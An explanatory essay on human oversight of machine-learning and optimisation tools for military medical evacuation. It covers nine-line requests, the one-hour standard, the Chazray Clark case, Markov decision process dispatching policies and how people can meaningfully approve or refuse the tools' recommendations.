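# Decision-maker-in-the-loop design for military AI planning tools: dashboards, what-if analysis and the division of work

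## Medical evacuation dispatching and the case for a human decision-maker

Military staffs use planning software to work out where to put scarce resources and how to use them when something happens. Some of this software uses machine learning to predict where demand will arise. Some of it optimises, searching the possible actions for those that score best on a formula its designers wrote. Such a tool has a decision-maker in the loop when its output is a recommendation and a person who is able to refuse it must decide before the action happens.

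Medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) moves casualties to treatment in dedicated vehicles or aircraft with medical care on board. Jenkins, Lunday and Robbins (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence for Medical Evacuation in Great-Power Conflict* that machine learning and optimisation should be used to advise the people who station and dispatch American evacuation vehicles. A dashboard would show these people the situation and the recommended decisions. They could also use it to try other policies and compare the predicted results, which is called what-if analysis.

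### From the request to the hospital

A unit with a casualty asks for help in a fixed nine-line format, usually by radio. Army Study Guide's *9 Line MEDEVAC Request* lists the pickup site first, then the radio frequency, the number of patients by urgency, and special equipment such as a hoist. Line 6 describes security at the site with one of four letters, where X means that enemy troops are in the area and the helicopter needs an armed escort. According to JSOM's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook*, the message gives controllers in operations centres the information they need to launch and manage the vehicles.

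The medic on the spot, or the senior soldier if there is no medic, decides how urgent the case is. Urgent patients should be evacuated within one hour, priority patients within four and routine patients within 24. *Strategic Location and Dispatch Management of Assets in a Military Medical Evacuation* (Jenkins, 2019) counts both urgent and priority cases as life-threatening. *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (Fischer, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training simulation built for the US Army's evacuation course, follows NATO doctrine, under which priority patients need prompt transfer but their injuries do not immediately threaten life. The difference matters when someone has to choose between patients, because it changes how dangerous it seems to make a priority patient wait.

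The military groups treatment facilities into levels called roles. As Fischer and colleagues describe them, a Role 1 has two or three medical staff with limited equipment, who give first trauma care and stabilise the patient. A Role 3 may be a large field hospital with surgery and room for hundreds. A Role 2 lies between them, and in the Army course the one-hour standard for urgent patients ends on arrival at a Role 2. Civilian ambulance services usually measure how fast they reach the patient, while the military measures the time to delivery at a treatment facility, because blood loss is the main cause of death on the battlefield and the casualty needs a place that can treat it.

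The general support aviation battalion commands the Army's evacuation helicopters and has the authority to launch them. An aeromedical evacuation officer in that battalion acts as dispatcher, the person with authority to assign a vehicle to a request. Launch authority is less settled for casualty aircraft outside this system, and the JSOM handbook includes "who is the launch authority" among the questions that medics should ask while planning. In the procedure that Jenkins models, the dispatcher can assign a helicopter, hold the request in a queue even when a helicopter is free, or decline it. A declined request goes to casualty evacuation (CASEVAC), which is transport in ordinary vehicles without medical care on board. A helicopter that accepts a mission is normally unavailable for another until it has flown to the collection point, loaded the casualties, delivered them to the nearest suitable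 facility, refueled and restocked.

### The one-hour standard

In 2009 US Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered that helicopters bring critically injured troops to treatment within 60 minutes. This halved the previous goal of two hours (Medical Xpress, 2015). The order was based on the idea of a "golden hour" after a severe injury, when treatment is more likely to save the patient.

Accounts differ on when the hour begins. Medical Xpress counts from the call for help, while Jenkins counts from the injury. Michael Yon, a writer who travelled with American units and criticized the Army's evacuation rules, complained in Small Wars Journal's *Golden Seconds* (2011) that the official clock started only when the nine-line request arrived. A unit under fire can take a long time to send that request.

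The main evidence for the standard is the study Medical Xpress reported, by Russ Kotwal and colleagues in *JAMA Surgery*. They compared 21,089 US casualties in Afghanistan before and after the order, between September 2001 and March 2014. Among the casualties with detailed records, the median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43, and the share of missions that finished within the hour rose from about 25 to 75 percent. Deaths among all casualties fell from 13.7 to 7.6 percent, a difference that Kotwal and colleagues put at 359 lives. The improvement came before casualties reached a facility, since the share who died after arriving alive barely changed (4.1 percent before the order, 4.3 percent after).

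A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of faster flights from the effects of everything else that changed in those years, and the same data suggest that treatment mattered as well as speed. Among the critically injured, 25.7 percent of those transported in an hour or less died before reaching a facility, compared with 30.2 percent of the rest. The figure was 6.8 percent for those who received a blood transfusion and 51.0 percent for those who did not. Part of the transfusion gap must be an artefact, since a casualty has to live long enough to receive blood.

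In newer work that measures time from the injury, Shackelford, Del Junco and colleagues (2023), in *The Golden Hour of Casualty Care*, found that handing a casualty to a surgical team within an hour was associated with a 66 percent lower risk of death in the first 24 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 18 to 86 percent, so the evidence that the risk was lower is much stronger than the estimate of how much lower. Because these comparisons only divide casualties into those within the hour and those beyond it, they give good reason to hurry but do not show that minute 61 is much worse than minute 59.

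### Planning before an operation, dispatching during it

Before an operation, medical planners choose where to station helicopters and ground ambulances, how many to put at each base, and when to move them as the fighting shifts. Dispatching happens during the operation and means deciding, one request at a time, which vehicle to send, if any. Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday make the same division between managing vehicles before combat and during it in *Optimising aerial military medical evacuation dispatching decisions via operations research techniques*.

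Planning is difficult because there are so many possible layouts. Jenkins and colleagues imagine 20 vehicles and six bases, with a chance to reposition every day for two weeks, and say there are more than 10,000 options to consider. That figure is very low. On a single day, there are 53,130 ways to spread the vehicles over the bases if the vehicles are interchangeable and the bases have unlimited space. If each vehicle is distinct, there are 6²⁰ ways, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

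The goals also conflict. For an invented operation in southern Azerbaijan, Jenkins built a planning model to cover as much of the expected demand as possible with few staging sites and few relocations between phases. Tighter limits on sites or relocations reduced coverage, so someone has to decide how much coverage to give up for a stable layout.

A dispatcher can assign a request to one of a handful of helicopters, queue it, or refuse it. The usual rule is the closest-available policy, under which the dispatcher sends the nearest free vehicle to each request. It is quick and easy to follow, and Jenkins and colleagues accept that it may be the best policy in a small or low-intensity conflict, but they worry about using it when helicopters are scarce. Suppose that one helicopter is free, a request comes in for a patient whose life is not in danger, and heavy fighting makes a life-threatening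 request likely very soon. Under the closest-available policy, the dispatcher sends the helicopter now, leaving none free if the more urgent request arrives. Fischer and colleagues report that participants in the Army's course regularly find it challenging to weigh fast evacuation against continued coverage.

Researchers have therefore computed dispatching policies that take likely future requests into account. The 2020 article cites a gain of over 30 percent on a response-time measure in a notional Syrian scenario, while Jenkins found little or no benefit in low-intensity conflict. So the case for optimisation rests mostly on large wars, where there does seem to be a shortage. Gipson (2025), in *Intra-Theater MEDEVAC Risks During LOCE*, notes that, according to multiple documents, the Army's evacuation capability is insufficient for large-scale combat against a near-equal enemy.

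The two decisions also allow very different amounts of time. A planner can spend an afternoon comparing layouts, but a dispatcher must decide quickly because any delay lowers a casualty's chance of survival. Jenkins and colleagues propose their dashboard without separating these uses, although a screen that suits the planner could burden the dispatcher.

### The evacuation of Chazray Clark

Jenkins and colleagues open their article with a death in southern Afghanistan. At 4:45 one morning in September 2011, Specialist Chazray Clark stepped on a bomb and lost both feet and his left forearm. A trained evacuation team was ready 1.5 miles away. Clark's unit sent its request within minutes, and his commanding officer, Lieutenant Colonel Mike Katona, was assured that a helicopter was on its way, but the crew was still waiting for orders 34 minutes after the call.

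CBS News reported in *Did military rules cost a soldier his life?* that the helicopter landed 47 minutes after the request, and that loading Clark and reaching the hospital took another 12. He arrived at 5:49, so the request would have gone out at about 4:50, which agrees with Yon's recollection that it was made some six minutes after the explosion.

| Time | Minutes since request | Event |
|---|---|---|
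| 4:45 | | The bomb explodes |
| about 4:50 | 0 | The unit sends its request |
| 5:24 | 34 | The helicopter sets off |
| about 5:37 | 47 | The helicopter lands at the pickup site |
| 5:49 | 59 | Clark reaches the hospital at Kandahar Air Field and dies moments later |

The helicopter was delayed because a rule barred it from going to that site without an armed escort, and no escort was free. Army evacuation helicopters carried red crosses, so under the Geneva Conventions they could not carry guns. The Associated Press, in *Soldier's Death Sparks Debate Over Arming Medevacs* (2012), reported that the Army first checked whether it could divert an escort already in the air, concluded that it could not, and then sent an Apache attack helicopter parked at Kandahar. Jenkins and colleagues call the pickup point secure, but the Associated Press says the military considered it "hot". Escorts were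 mandatory for hot sites. Where militants were only in the area, aviation commanders and troops on the ground assessed the risk.

Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether Clark would have lived with faster transport. Yon estimated that an armed evacuation helicopter could have had Clark in the air within 12 minutes of the call. The Army replied that guns would add about 600 pounds to each aircraft, reduce the number of patients it could carry, and be far less precise than an Apache's.

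The case is an awkward illustration of the article's argument, because a suitable helicopter was already close by and a better choice among helicopters would have changed nothing. An optimiser that treated the escort rule as fixed would have had to wait too. Better planning might have helped, and Jenkins and colleagues suggest stationing escorts nearer to regions where more danger is expected. A shared display might at least have shown Katona that the helicopter had not left. But commanders had to decide whether to keep the rule at all, weighing the lives of crews against the lives of casualties. Jenkins's 2019 dispatching model largely set the problem aside by assuming collection points secure enough to reduce the need for escorts. A thesis supervised by Jenkins, Dennie (2021), later took it up, examining how threat levels at the collection point affect medical evacuation performance.

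The case also shows how a target can hide a failure. Clark's evacuation met the one-hour standard by one minute. The Army defended its escort policy by telling the Associated Press that 167 missions for the most critically injured had taken longer than an hour in the previous year, only nine of them because of a wait for an escort. That count leaves out escort waits on missions that still finished within the hour, as Clark's did.

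### The argument for a dashboard

Phillip Jenkins, Brian Lunday and Matthew Robbins, who wrote the 2020 article, worked at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the Air Force's graduate school in Ohio. Their field was operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources. Jenkins was a serving Air Force captain with nearly eight years as an analyst. Lunday had spent 24 years in the Army, partly as a combat engineer, and Robbins had spent 20 years in the Air Force, in intelligence and analysis. Lunday and Robbins had supervised Jenkins's dissertation on where to station evacuation helicopters and how to dispatch them.

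When the article appeared, the institute was examining various evacuation scenarios to find out whether these techniques were viable and useful in active operations. It planned to win over senior leaders next. The article does not describe a working dashboard or a trial with dispatchers. The institute has since continued its modelling research. *Characterizing military medical evacuation dispatching and delivery policies* (Frial, Jenkins and Robbins, 2024) compared eight policies and found that the capability and capacity of treatment facilities strongly affect the whole system's performance.

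Their argument for keeping a person in charge comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. There are too many ways to station and send evacuation vehicles for people to find the best one without quantitative analysis.
2. Events occur that the model does not contain, such as the breakdown of a helicopter or a drone's sighting of the enemy in a new place.
3. Some considerations in hard and ethical decisions resist quantification, so nobody can enter them as data.
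4. A readily understood dashboard with what-if analysis lets its users grasp the consequences of different policies in different scenarios.
5. The outputs of the models should therefore go to a human decision-maker as recommendations.

The search is large enough to justify using the machine, but a person is still needed to handle surprises and considerations that can't be quantified. The dashboard has to combine the model's search with the person's judgment. This works only if the person can tell when the model has missed something and when it has found a better option than a human could, and overrides it only in the first case. Jenkins and colleagues' conclusion depends on this assumption, but they do not argue for it.

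## What the optimiser produces: a dispatching policy

The optimisers in this research do most of their computation before any request arrives. They produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the model can represent. When a request comes in, the software looks up the current situation in the policy and recommends the matching action to the dispatcher. To judge when to trust a recommendation, the dispatcher needs to know roughly how researchers compute the policy and what they leave out.

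### One helicopter and two patients

Suppose that one helicopter is free and a request arrives for a priority patient. The dispatcher can send the helicopter, or hold it back and leave the patient to a ground ambulance. Evacuating this patient by helicopter scores 1 point and evacuating by ground scores 0.6. While the helicopter would be away, an urgent request may follow, with probability p. Meeting that request at once scores 10 points, but meeting it late, after the helicopter returns, scores only 4. The expected scores are:

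Send = 1 + 4p

Hold = 0.6 + 10p

Holding loses 0.4 points for certain and gains 6 points with probability p, so it is the better choice when 6p is greater than 0.4, or p is above about 6.7 percent. At p = 10 percent, holding scores 1.6 and sending scores 1.4. Under the closest-available policy, the dispatcher would send the helicopter whatever the value of p.

The threshold is 0.4 divided by 6, so whoever chooses the scores also chooses how likely an urgent request must be before a priority patient has to go by road. The arithmetic does not show that 10, 4, 1 and 0.6 are the right numbers.

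Holding will also look like a mistake most of the time. When p is 10 percent, no urgent request follows on about 90 of every 100 occasions, and the priority patient has a slower journey with no benefit. The gains on the other ten occasions outweigh these losses by 20 points in total. But a dispatcher who learned only from experience would see the recommendation fail nine times out of ten, and could reasonably start to refuse it.

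### From one decision to a whole war

The example ends after one more request. In a real operation requests keep coming, and each dispatch changes which helicopters are free for the next one. Researchers describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2018), in *Examining military medical evacuation dispatching policies utilizing a Markov decision process model*, built one for an invented operation in southern Afghanistan, with one helicopter in Helmand province and one in Kandahar, each next to a hospital. Their model has five parts:

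- The state is everything the model records about the present moment. Here it consists of what each helicopter is doing (idle, or on a mission in one of the two provinces), how many urgent and priority requests are waiting from each province, and which request, if any, has just arrived.
- The actions are the choices open to the dispatcher in that state: assign an idle helicopter, put the request in a queue, or reject it, which passes it to casualty evacuation (CASEVAC). When a helicopter comes back, the dispatcher can assign it to a waiting request or keep it in reserve.
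- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The next event is always either a new request or a helicopter finishing its mission. Requests arrive at random, on average once an hour, with 63 percent from Helmand and half of them urgent.
- The reward is the score for an assignment. It is 10e^(−t/60) for an urgent request and e^(−t/240) for a priority request, where t is the expected number of minutes from assigning the helicopter to handing over the patient. Requests that sit in the queue incur a running cost.
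- The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further in the future they fall. Jenkins and colleagues set it to 0.99 per step of the model.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system reached the present state.

Most of the reasons for departing from the closest-available policy are in the reward formula. The Helmand helicopter takes about 34 minutes to deliver a patient from Helmand, and the Kandahar helicopter takes about 48. Using the slower helicopter lowers the reward from 5.65 to 4.48 for an urgent patient but only from 0.87 to 0.82 for a priority patient, so the optimiser loses very little reward by making a priority patient wait for a more distant aircraft. The formula also has no sharp drop at the one-hour standard, since an urgent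 patient delivered in 59 minutes scores 3.74 and one delivered in 61 scores 3.62.

Discounting determines how much a future patient counts. By the study's figures, the model's steps average about 14 minutes apart, so a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward roughly every 16 hours. A patient evacuated 24 hours from now counts about a third as much as the same patient evacuated now. Presumably no commander would weigh patients this way. Modellers discount because it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. *A markov decision process model for the optimal dispatch of military medical* (Keneally, Robbins and Lunday, 2014) instead maximises the long-run average reward, which gives every patient equal weight whenever the request arrives.

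### The Bellman equation and policy iteration

The value of a state, J(s), is the total discounted reward that the dispatcher can expect from that state onwards by making the best possible decision every time. The Bellman equation defines it:

J(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the highest total that any available action gives when its immediate reward is added to the expected discounted value of the next state. In the example with one helicopter, 1 and 0.6 are the immediate rewards, and 4p and 10p stand in for the sum.

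The equation seems circular because J appears on both sides. But there is one such equation for each state, and a computer can solve them all together. Jenkins and colleagues did this by policy iteration, which works as follows:

1. Start with any policy, for example the closest-available policy.
2. Work out the value of every state under that policy. With the policy fixed there is no longer a maximum to take, so each state gives an ordinary linear equation and the computer solves the whole set.
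3. Go through the states one by one. In each, compare every allowed action, on the assumption that the dispatcher takes it once and follows the old policy afterwards. Write down the best one.
4. If no entry has changed, stop, because the policy now satisfies the Bellman equation. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new policy.

Each round produces a policy at least as good as the one before, and the number of possible policies is finite, so the procedure ends at an optimal policy. With p at 10 percent, the starting entry for the one-helicopter example is "send". In step 3 the computer compares 1.4 with 1.6 and changes the entry to "hold".

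For the two-helicopter model, policy iteration took 2.23 seconds on a workstation. A commercial solver using linear programming, another exact method, took 56 seconds at its faster setting and almost 11 minutes at its slower one. Keneally and colleagues used value iteration, a related method which starts from a rough guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation until they settle. This took less than a second for their four-helicopter model, which had far fewer states because requests could not queue.

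### Why large cases need approximation

The two-helicopter model has 3² × 6⁴ × 5 = 58,320 states. Each helicopter can be in three conditions (3²), each of the four queues (urgent and priority, for each province) can hold zero to five requests (6⁴), and the newly arrived request can be any of four kinds or absent (5).

The number of states grows very fast. *Using Markov Decision Processes with Heterogeneous Queueing Systems to Examine Military MEDEVAC* (Jenkins, 2017), the master's thesis behind the 2018 article, added a third helicopter and a third province. That model has 326,592 states with each queue limited to two requests. Raising the limit to five would increase that to almost 21 million.

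Planning problems grow in the same way. With the 20 vehicles and six bases of the 2020 article, there are about 10⁶⁶ possible plans for two weeks of daily repositioning, even if the vehicles are interchangeable. A dispatching model with 20 helicopters, six zones and the same queues as the two-helicopter model would have about 2 × 10²⁷ states. An exact policy needs an entry for each state, and no computer could calculate or store a table that large.

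Researchers then use approximate dynamic programming, which replaces the table of values with a formula that estimates the value of any state from a description of it. In the 2019 dissertation, Jenkins used policy iteration with an approximate evaluation step. The computer simulates requests and dispatches under the current policy and fits a formula to the rewards that follow. The improved policy is to choose, in each situation, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future value. The cycle then repeats with new simulations. Jenkins fitted the formula with a least-squares method and, separately, with a neural network, which gave significantly better policies in all 30 cases tested.

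Policy iteration on a full table is guaranteed to find the best policy for the model. Approximation makes large problems manageable but loses that guarantee, so the only way to find out whether the resulting policy is good is to test it against a benchmark.

### How much better the computed policies are

Most of these studies use the closest-available policy as the baseline. Keneally and colleagues modelled four helicopters in four provinces of southern Afghanistan and included the threat at the pickup site and possible delays waiting for an armed escort. An evacuation within 60 minutes earned 10 points for each urgent patient and 1 for each priority patient, while routine patients and late evacuations earned nothing.

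The optimal policy scored 1.57 and the closest-available policy 1.568, a difference of about a tenth of a percent. The article's conclusion puts the gain at 0.01, which does not match these scores. A third policy, which confined every helicopter to its own province, scored 1.49. Letting helicopters cross provincial boundaries therefore improved the score far more than replacing the closest-available policy with the optimal one.

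That result is unsurprising because the scenario was so quiet. A request arrived about every five and a half hours, and under the closest-available policy even the busiest helicopter was out on missions only about 7 percent of the time. There was seldom a second patient to reserve a helicopter for. When Keneally and colleagues raised the rate to one request every 30 minutes, the optimal policy changed in six of the ten combinations of busy and idle helicopters they examined.

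In the 2018 model, with two helicopters and a request every hour, the gains were larger but depended on what "closest-available" meant. The rule specifies which free helicopter to send but not what to do when none is free, so Jenkins and colleagues tried three versions. The policy fell 0.74 percent short of the optimum if the dispatcher queued only urgent requests, 2.21 percent if the dispatcher queued everything, and 5.73 percent if the dispatcher queued nothing. The spread among the three versions is much wider than the gap between the best version and the optimum, so a staff would get most of the benefit without an optimiser simply by queueing only urgent requests. In the 2017 thesis, Jenkins recommends this rule for cases where the optimal policy is impractical.

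The case for the optimiser is stronger when the system is under strain. The best simple version's shortfall, averaged over the combinations of settings that Jenkins tested, rose from 0.57 percent with a request every 75 minutes to 2.47 percent with one every 45. Halving the helicopters' speed, as bad weather or poor maintenance might do, raised it from 0.74 to 7.95 percent. Confining each helicopter to its own province raised it to 7.45 percent, and under that restriction the version that queued everything fell 23.64 percent short.

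The largest percentage improvement comes from Rettke and colleagues (2016), whose policy was nearly 31 percent better than the closest-available policy, according to Jenkins and colleagues. This is almost certainly the Syrian result cited in the 2020 article. Rettke and colleagues used approximate dynamic programming because the problem was too large for exact methods. Their dispatcher could not refuse a request, so the improvement did not come from turning patients away.

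In a 2019 dissertation, Jenkins tested 30 variants of a high-intensity war in southern Azerbaijan. The neural-network policies significantly outperformed the closest-available policy in 27 of them, and the least-squares policies did so in 24. In the baseline variant, the neural-network policy cut the average response time for urgent requests by 39 minutes. That is a very large reduction against a one-hour target, but the average covers only the patients whom helicopters carried. If a policy has the dispatcher refuse more requests, the average can improve without helping the patients refused, so it has to be read alongside the refusal rates.

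| Study | Modelled setting | Comparison rule | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keneally and colleagues | Four helicopters, southern Afghanistan, a request about every 5.5 hours | Closest available | Rule falls about 0.1% short of the optimum |
| Keneally and colleagues | Same | Own province only | Rule falls about 5% short |
| Jenkins and colleagues, 2018 | Two helicopters, southern Afghanistan, a request every hour | Closest available, three queueing rules | Rules fall 0.74% to 5.73% short |
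| Jenkins and colleagues, 2018 | Same, with each helicopter confined to its province | Same three rules, also confined | Rules fall 7.45% to 23.64% short |
| Jenkins, 2017 | Three helicopters, southern Afghanistan, a request every hour | Closest available, three queueing rules | Rules fall 3.48% to 5.79% short |
| Rettke and colleagues, 2016 | A problem too large for exact methods | Closest available | Computed policy nearly 31% better |
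| Jenkins, 2019 | High-intensity war, southern Azerbaijan | Closest available | Neural-network policy better in 27 of 30 cases |

All of these gains are simulated or calculated, and nobody in these studies used a policy to dispatch a real helicopter. The researchers had no open casualty data for the operations they modelled, so they placed the casualties near supply routes, rivers or the sites of past attacks and drew the rest at random. Civilian research has better data. Keneally and colleagues cite Schmid (2012), who used records from Vienna's ambulance service and found that response time could fall by nearly 13 percent, but this result also came from a model.

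The exact results also call for caution because Jenkins and colleagues scored the optimal policy in the same model they used to compute it, where no other policy can beat it. The shortfall of 0.74 percent therefore measures how much worse a simple rule performs if the model is right. It provides no evidence that the model is right, and a modest error in the assumptions could easily outweigh a difference of that size. The 27 wins out of 30 are more informative because an approximate policy can fail the test, but that test also relied on the modeller's assumptions about the war.

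The percentages are also hard to translate into lives. Jenkins and colleagues write that even small gaps will mean more lives saved over a long period, but the scores are not survival rates. In the 2017 thesis, Jenkins acknowledges that data linking response times to battlefield deaths were too thin to support a reliable survival curve. The exponential formula plausibly assumes that survival falls with delay, and faster for urgent patients. However, the speed of the fall comes from the Army's evacuation deadlines of 60 and 240 minutes, and the tenfold weight on urgent patients was a choice.

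### When the urgency label is wrong

These models treat the urgency of each request as known. In practice someone at the scene judges it, perhaps within minutes of an explosion, and can rate it too high or too low. The Army's rules also distort it somewhat, because the most severely injured casualty sets the category for everyone in the request.

McLay and Mayorga (2013) studied this problem for civilian ambulances, using an MDP in which dispatchers sometimes misjudge how urgent a call is. As Jenkins summarises their findings, it is better to over-respond, treating calls of doubtful urgency as serious, when such errors are common, and better to under-respond when they are rare. A planner who computes a policy as though urgency were always judged correctly may therefore get the wrong one.

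In the one-helicopter example, a small rate of labelling error can change the best decision. Suppose that a fraction q of patients labelled priority are in fact urgent, and that such a patient scores 10 by helicopter and 4 by ground ambulance. Sending now scores 1 + 9q + 4p and holding scores 0.6 + 3.4q + 10p. With p at 10 percent, sending now is better once q exceeds about 3.6 percent, so the dispatcher should send the helicopter if one "priority" patient in 25 is really urgent.

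The opposite error also weakens the case for holding a helicopter, because the dispatcher gains less from having one ready if some of the requests labelled urgent are really for priority patients. With either error, a policy computed on perfect labels overstates the benefit of reserving a helicopter. The person on the radio may be able to notice wrong labels, for instance when a medic sounds unsure about the category or a particular unit marks everything urgent, but the software receives only the letter on the form.

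### What the policy leaves out

An exact policy is a table with an action for each state. Suppose the Helmand helicopter is idle, the Kandahar helicopter is busy, and a priority request arrives from Kandahar. The action is to queue the request if the Kandahar helicopter is on a mission in its own province, and to reject the request if that helicopter is on a mission in Helmand. The dispatcher does not send the idle helicopter in either case.

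Jenkins and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A Kandahar helicopter working close to home needs about 37 minutes for a mission, whereas a mission in Helmand takes about 67 minutes. The patient can therefore wait for the Kandahar helicopter, while the Helmand helicopter stays free for an urgent request or a request from its own province. But they worked this out afterwards from the entries and the mission times. The table itself contains no reasons. Software could display each action's expected score next to the recommendation, which would show the dispatcher how close the decision was but not the reason for it. An approximate policy is even harder to inspect because it replaces the table with a fitted formula that turns a description of the situation into a number.

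The entries can also change abruptly with the assumptions. When both helicopters are idle and there is a request every 29 minutes or more, the optimal policy in the 2018 model is to send the nearest helicopter to every priority patient. At one request every 26 to 28 minutes, the dispatcher should refuse priority patients from Helmand but still send a helicopter to those from Kandahar. At one every 25 minutes or less, the dispatcher should refuse all priority patients. Planners have to estimate the rate before the fighting starts, and they are very unlikely to be able to tell 25 minutes from 29.

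The policy also does not always change in one direction as requests become less frequent. *A Markov Decision Process Model for the Optimal Dispatch of Military Medical* (Keneally, 2014), the thesis from which the article grew, gives one set of assignments for four idle helicopters when requests arrive every 28 to 79 minutes, and a different set both when they arrive every 9 to 27 minutes and when they arrive every 80 minutes or more. A dispatcher who knows the right assignments for a busy day and a quiet day therefore cannot safely infer those for a day in between.

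An optimal policy is optimal only for the modelled world, which is simpler than the real one. In the 2018 model, the hospitals never fill up, any helicopter can carry out any mission, and no helicopter breaks down or changes course in flight. Requests arrive at a steady average rate, independently of one another, although a single attack can produce several at once. A patient whom the dispatcher refuses counts as zero in the model, whether the journey by road takes 40 minutes or six hours.

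The model includes delays caused by armed escorts but does not capture what happens when no escort is available. Keneally and colleagues assumed, from military records, that 31 percent of missions need an escort, that 4 percent of those are delayed because of it, and that the average delay is ten minutes. Together, these figures add about seven seconds to the average mission. They also assumed that escorts were plentiful, and warned that the model might not hold where they were few. On the night in 2011 when Chazray Clark was waiting for a helicopter, no escort was free. A seven-second average cannot represent that situation, and the policy cannot treat it differently because the availability of escorts is not part of the state.

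Some gaps concern values, not facts. When Jenkins and colleagues confined each helicopter to its own province, they found that the optimal policy was sometimes to refuse an urgent patient. If the province's helicopter was busy and one urgent request was already waiting, the next urgent request from that province went to CASEVAC, because the formula's penalty for a second patient in the queue was larger than its reward for the eventual evacuation.

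Jenkins and colleagues recognise that commanders may not accept this. They advise lowering the penalty for waiting or raising the reward for urgent patients until the refusals stop. That would work, but the commander must notice the refusals in a table of tens of thousands of entries and have an analyst at hand to turn the objection into a new number and recompute the policy.

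## What a decision-maker in the loop does, and what the machine does

Jenkins and colleagues put the phrase "decision-maker in the loop" in a heading of their 2020 article but never define it. On a loose reading, a dispatcher who presses "accept" all night without looking at the screen would qualify. On a more useful definition, a person is in the loop for an action if the action cannot happen until that person decides, and if four conditions hold:

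- Authority: the person may refuse the recommendation, and the refusal takes effect.
- Time: the person can weigh the recommendation against an alternative before the delay does more harm than a wrong choice would.
- Information: the person knows, or can find out, something relevant that the tool's output does not contain.
- Grasp of consequences: the person can tell roughly what will follow from accepting and from refusing, including for patients who have not yet called.

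Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A mandatory escort rule like the one that delayed Chazray Clark's helicopter takes away the dispatcher's authority to order an unescorted launch, however good the reasons. A lack of information is easier to overlook. A dispatcher who sees only the tool's output can do little except repeat its calculation, more slowly and less accurately. The dispatcher's advantage is being able to question the medic over the radio.

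Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, describe a case of authority without information in civil aviation. A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami when the airline's flight dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead. The dispatcher and the captain agreed on a new route, and air traffic control approved it. The next controller rejected the new route because it was congested, and sent the aircraft back to the old one. That controller had the authority to refuse but no access to the weather data that explained the change. The dispatcher, who had about 30 other flights to look after, thought the matter was settled and did not notice the reversal. The storms closed Miami and cut the aircraft off from its usable alternate airports, and it ran very low on fuel before it got through severe turbulence and landed.

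### Approval, veto and sign-off

Two other roles resemble that of a decision-maker in the loop. A supervisor with a veto watches a machine that acts unless someone stops it. Military writers often call this being "on the loop". A person who gives formal sign-off must approve each action but lacks the time, information or understanding to do anything else.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses an influential ten-level scale of automation, running from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without regard to the human. Approval and veto are adjacent levels on this scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time.

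The difference matters most when nobody answers. If the dispatcher is busy or the connection has failed, a tool at level 5 does nothing, while a tool at level 6 launches the helicopter. Doing nothing is usually the safer default in debates about weapons, but it may be the more dangerous one for a bleeding casualty. A veto could therefore be better for some urgent requests, such as when a helicopter is free, the pickup site is secure and no other patient is waiting. Using a veto in those cases takes the person out of the loop, so a staff that chooses it should describe the arrangement as supervision.

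Sign-off without real review is hard to detect because it leaves the same records as real approval. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that dispatchers are skipping the review, since the recommendations may be good. A staff can learn more by inserting a few faulty recommendations during training and counting how many the dispatchers refuse.

### Dividing the work by stage

Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work of a person or machine into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Under this model, they should judge a proposed division first by how it affects people's workload, their awareness of the situation, their tendency to stop checking, and the loss of skills they no longer practise. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria.

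The stages help show where a handover occurs but are less reliable for predicting what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a critic of such models that the models may not describe how operators behave.

Applied to evacuation, the stages suggest the following division.

| Task | Stage | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Analysing | The machine, while intelligence staff check its inputs | Software can combine mission plans, enemy positions and past casualties. Staff may know that the coming battle will be different. |
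| Stationing vehicles | Choosing | The machine searches and a planner picks a layout | There are too many layouts to search by hand, but there is time to compare a few good ones. |
| Proposing a dispatch | Choosing | The machine | It can take account of likely later requests within seconds. |
| Approving a launch | Choosing, just before acting | The dispatcher | The dispatcher can hear the radio, has authority over the crew and can ask questions. |
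| Handling exceptions | All four | The dispatcher, with the machine recalculating where it can | The model may have no state that matches the event. |
| Setting the objective's weights | Before all four | The commander, with medical advice and an analyst | The weights express what matters more, which casualty data cannot settle. |

The forecasting row is less certain than it looks. Jenkins and colleagues say that a machine-learning model can accurately predict demand in each combat region, and they point to more than 4,500 American evacuation requests from Afghanistan between 2001 and 2014. But they also say that such models need historical data representative of future events. A war against a major power would probably produce far more injuries, of different kinds and in different places, so forecasts based on the old requests could be wrong. The best dispatch depends on how likely an urgent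 request is, so an intelligence officer who doubts the forecast can change the dispatch without touching the dispatching software.

Exceptions can affect several stages at once. When a helicopter breaks down, the dispatcher can mark it as unavailable and let the software recalculate, because the model can already represent a busy helicopter. When no armed escort is free and the model does not include escorts, recalculating does not help. The dispatcher then has to gather the facts, work out the options and choose, and may be out of practice after months of approving recommendations.

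The objectives that Jenkins and colleagues list include covering as much demand as possible, responding quickly, moving vehicles rarely and keeping crews safe. They propose giving each objective a weight and comparing the resulting plans, but they do not say who should choose the weights. The four stages do not cover that choice either, because they describe how to get from information to action once the goal is fixed.

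### Four ways to share one decision

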